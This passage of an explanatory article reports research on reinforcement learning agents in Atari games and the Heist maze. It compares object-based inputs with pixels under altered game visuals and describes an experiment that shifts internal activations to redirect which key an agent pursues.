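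Planes did not protect agents against changes in the rules or layout. In River Raid, agents given planes did worse than agents given pixels when the river became straight, probably because the planes did not show the river. The Pong result for planes is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1 to 20. Agents that received only a list of object positions kept a perfect score in recoloured Boxing but lost every point when the Pong opponent stopped moving, a failure that a recolouring test alone would have missed.

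Object maps also mean that a colour swap would reveal little about the agent, provided the software still detected the balls correctly. If B1 and B2 each had a separate plane, the agent could follow B1 whatever its colour, but only because the software had already identified the ball. If both balls shared one plane, the agent would have to distinguish them by a cue other than colour, such as the opponent's paddle.

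That proviso can matter. When the researchers turned the enemies in the game Amidar from warriors into pigs without changing how they behaved, agents with planes fell from 526 points to 108. Agents with a single map of all objects scored 520 before the change and 531 after. The agents with planes probably did worse because the software moved the pigs to a different plane, so enemies no longer appeared where those agents had learned to detect them.

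Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, also combined object maps with raw pixels. This made agents more robust than pixels alone and helped them learn from less experience. Such an agent can still see brightness, so a colour swap on its frozen network would show whether it had come to rely on the object maps or still followed the pixels.

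Derstroff and colleagues replaced the image with a list of objects. Agents lost 4% of their performance on altered Atari games when the list gave each object's position relative to an important object such as the player. A similar network lost 30% when positions were relative to the screen. Neither list included colour, so the difference must come from how the agents handled other changes.

### Changing the network instead of the image

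Attention maps show what a network responds to, but researchers can also change the network's internal activity and see whether the agent chooses differently. They did this with an agent trained on Heist, a maze game where the player collects blue, green and red keys in that order and then takes a gem. For the test, they removed the locks and put each of the four objects in a different arm of a cross-shaped maze, so the agent could go straight to any of them.

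The unaltered agent went to the blue key 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 instead sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze, so the changes had redirected it rather than broken its play.

The researchers traced this effect to negative activations over parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. These activations rose towards zero as the agent collected the keys, so adding a constant may have made the network respond as if it were later in the game. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, the agent always went to the remaining one. It still avoided the altered arms after they shuffled the objects, which suggests that this signal steers the agent by location rather than by object.

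The evidence comes mostly from one version of one network, and the large shifts may have produced activity that never occurs in normal play. But the experiment shows that the agent could find the green key despite strongly preferring the blue one. It can't show whether the agent follows colour or role, because each key always had the same colour and the same place in the sequence. If colour is also the only visible difference between the keys, swapping their colours wouldn't separate the two explanations either.
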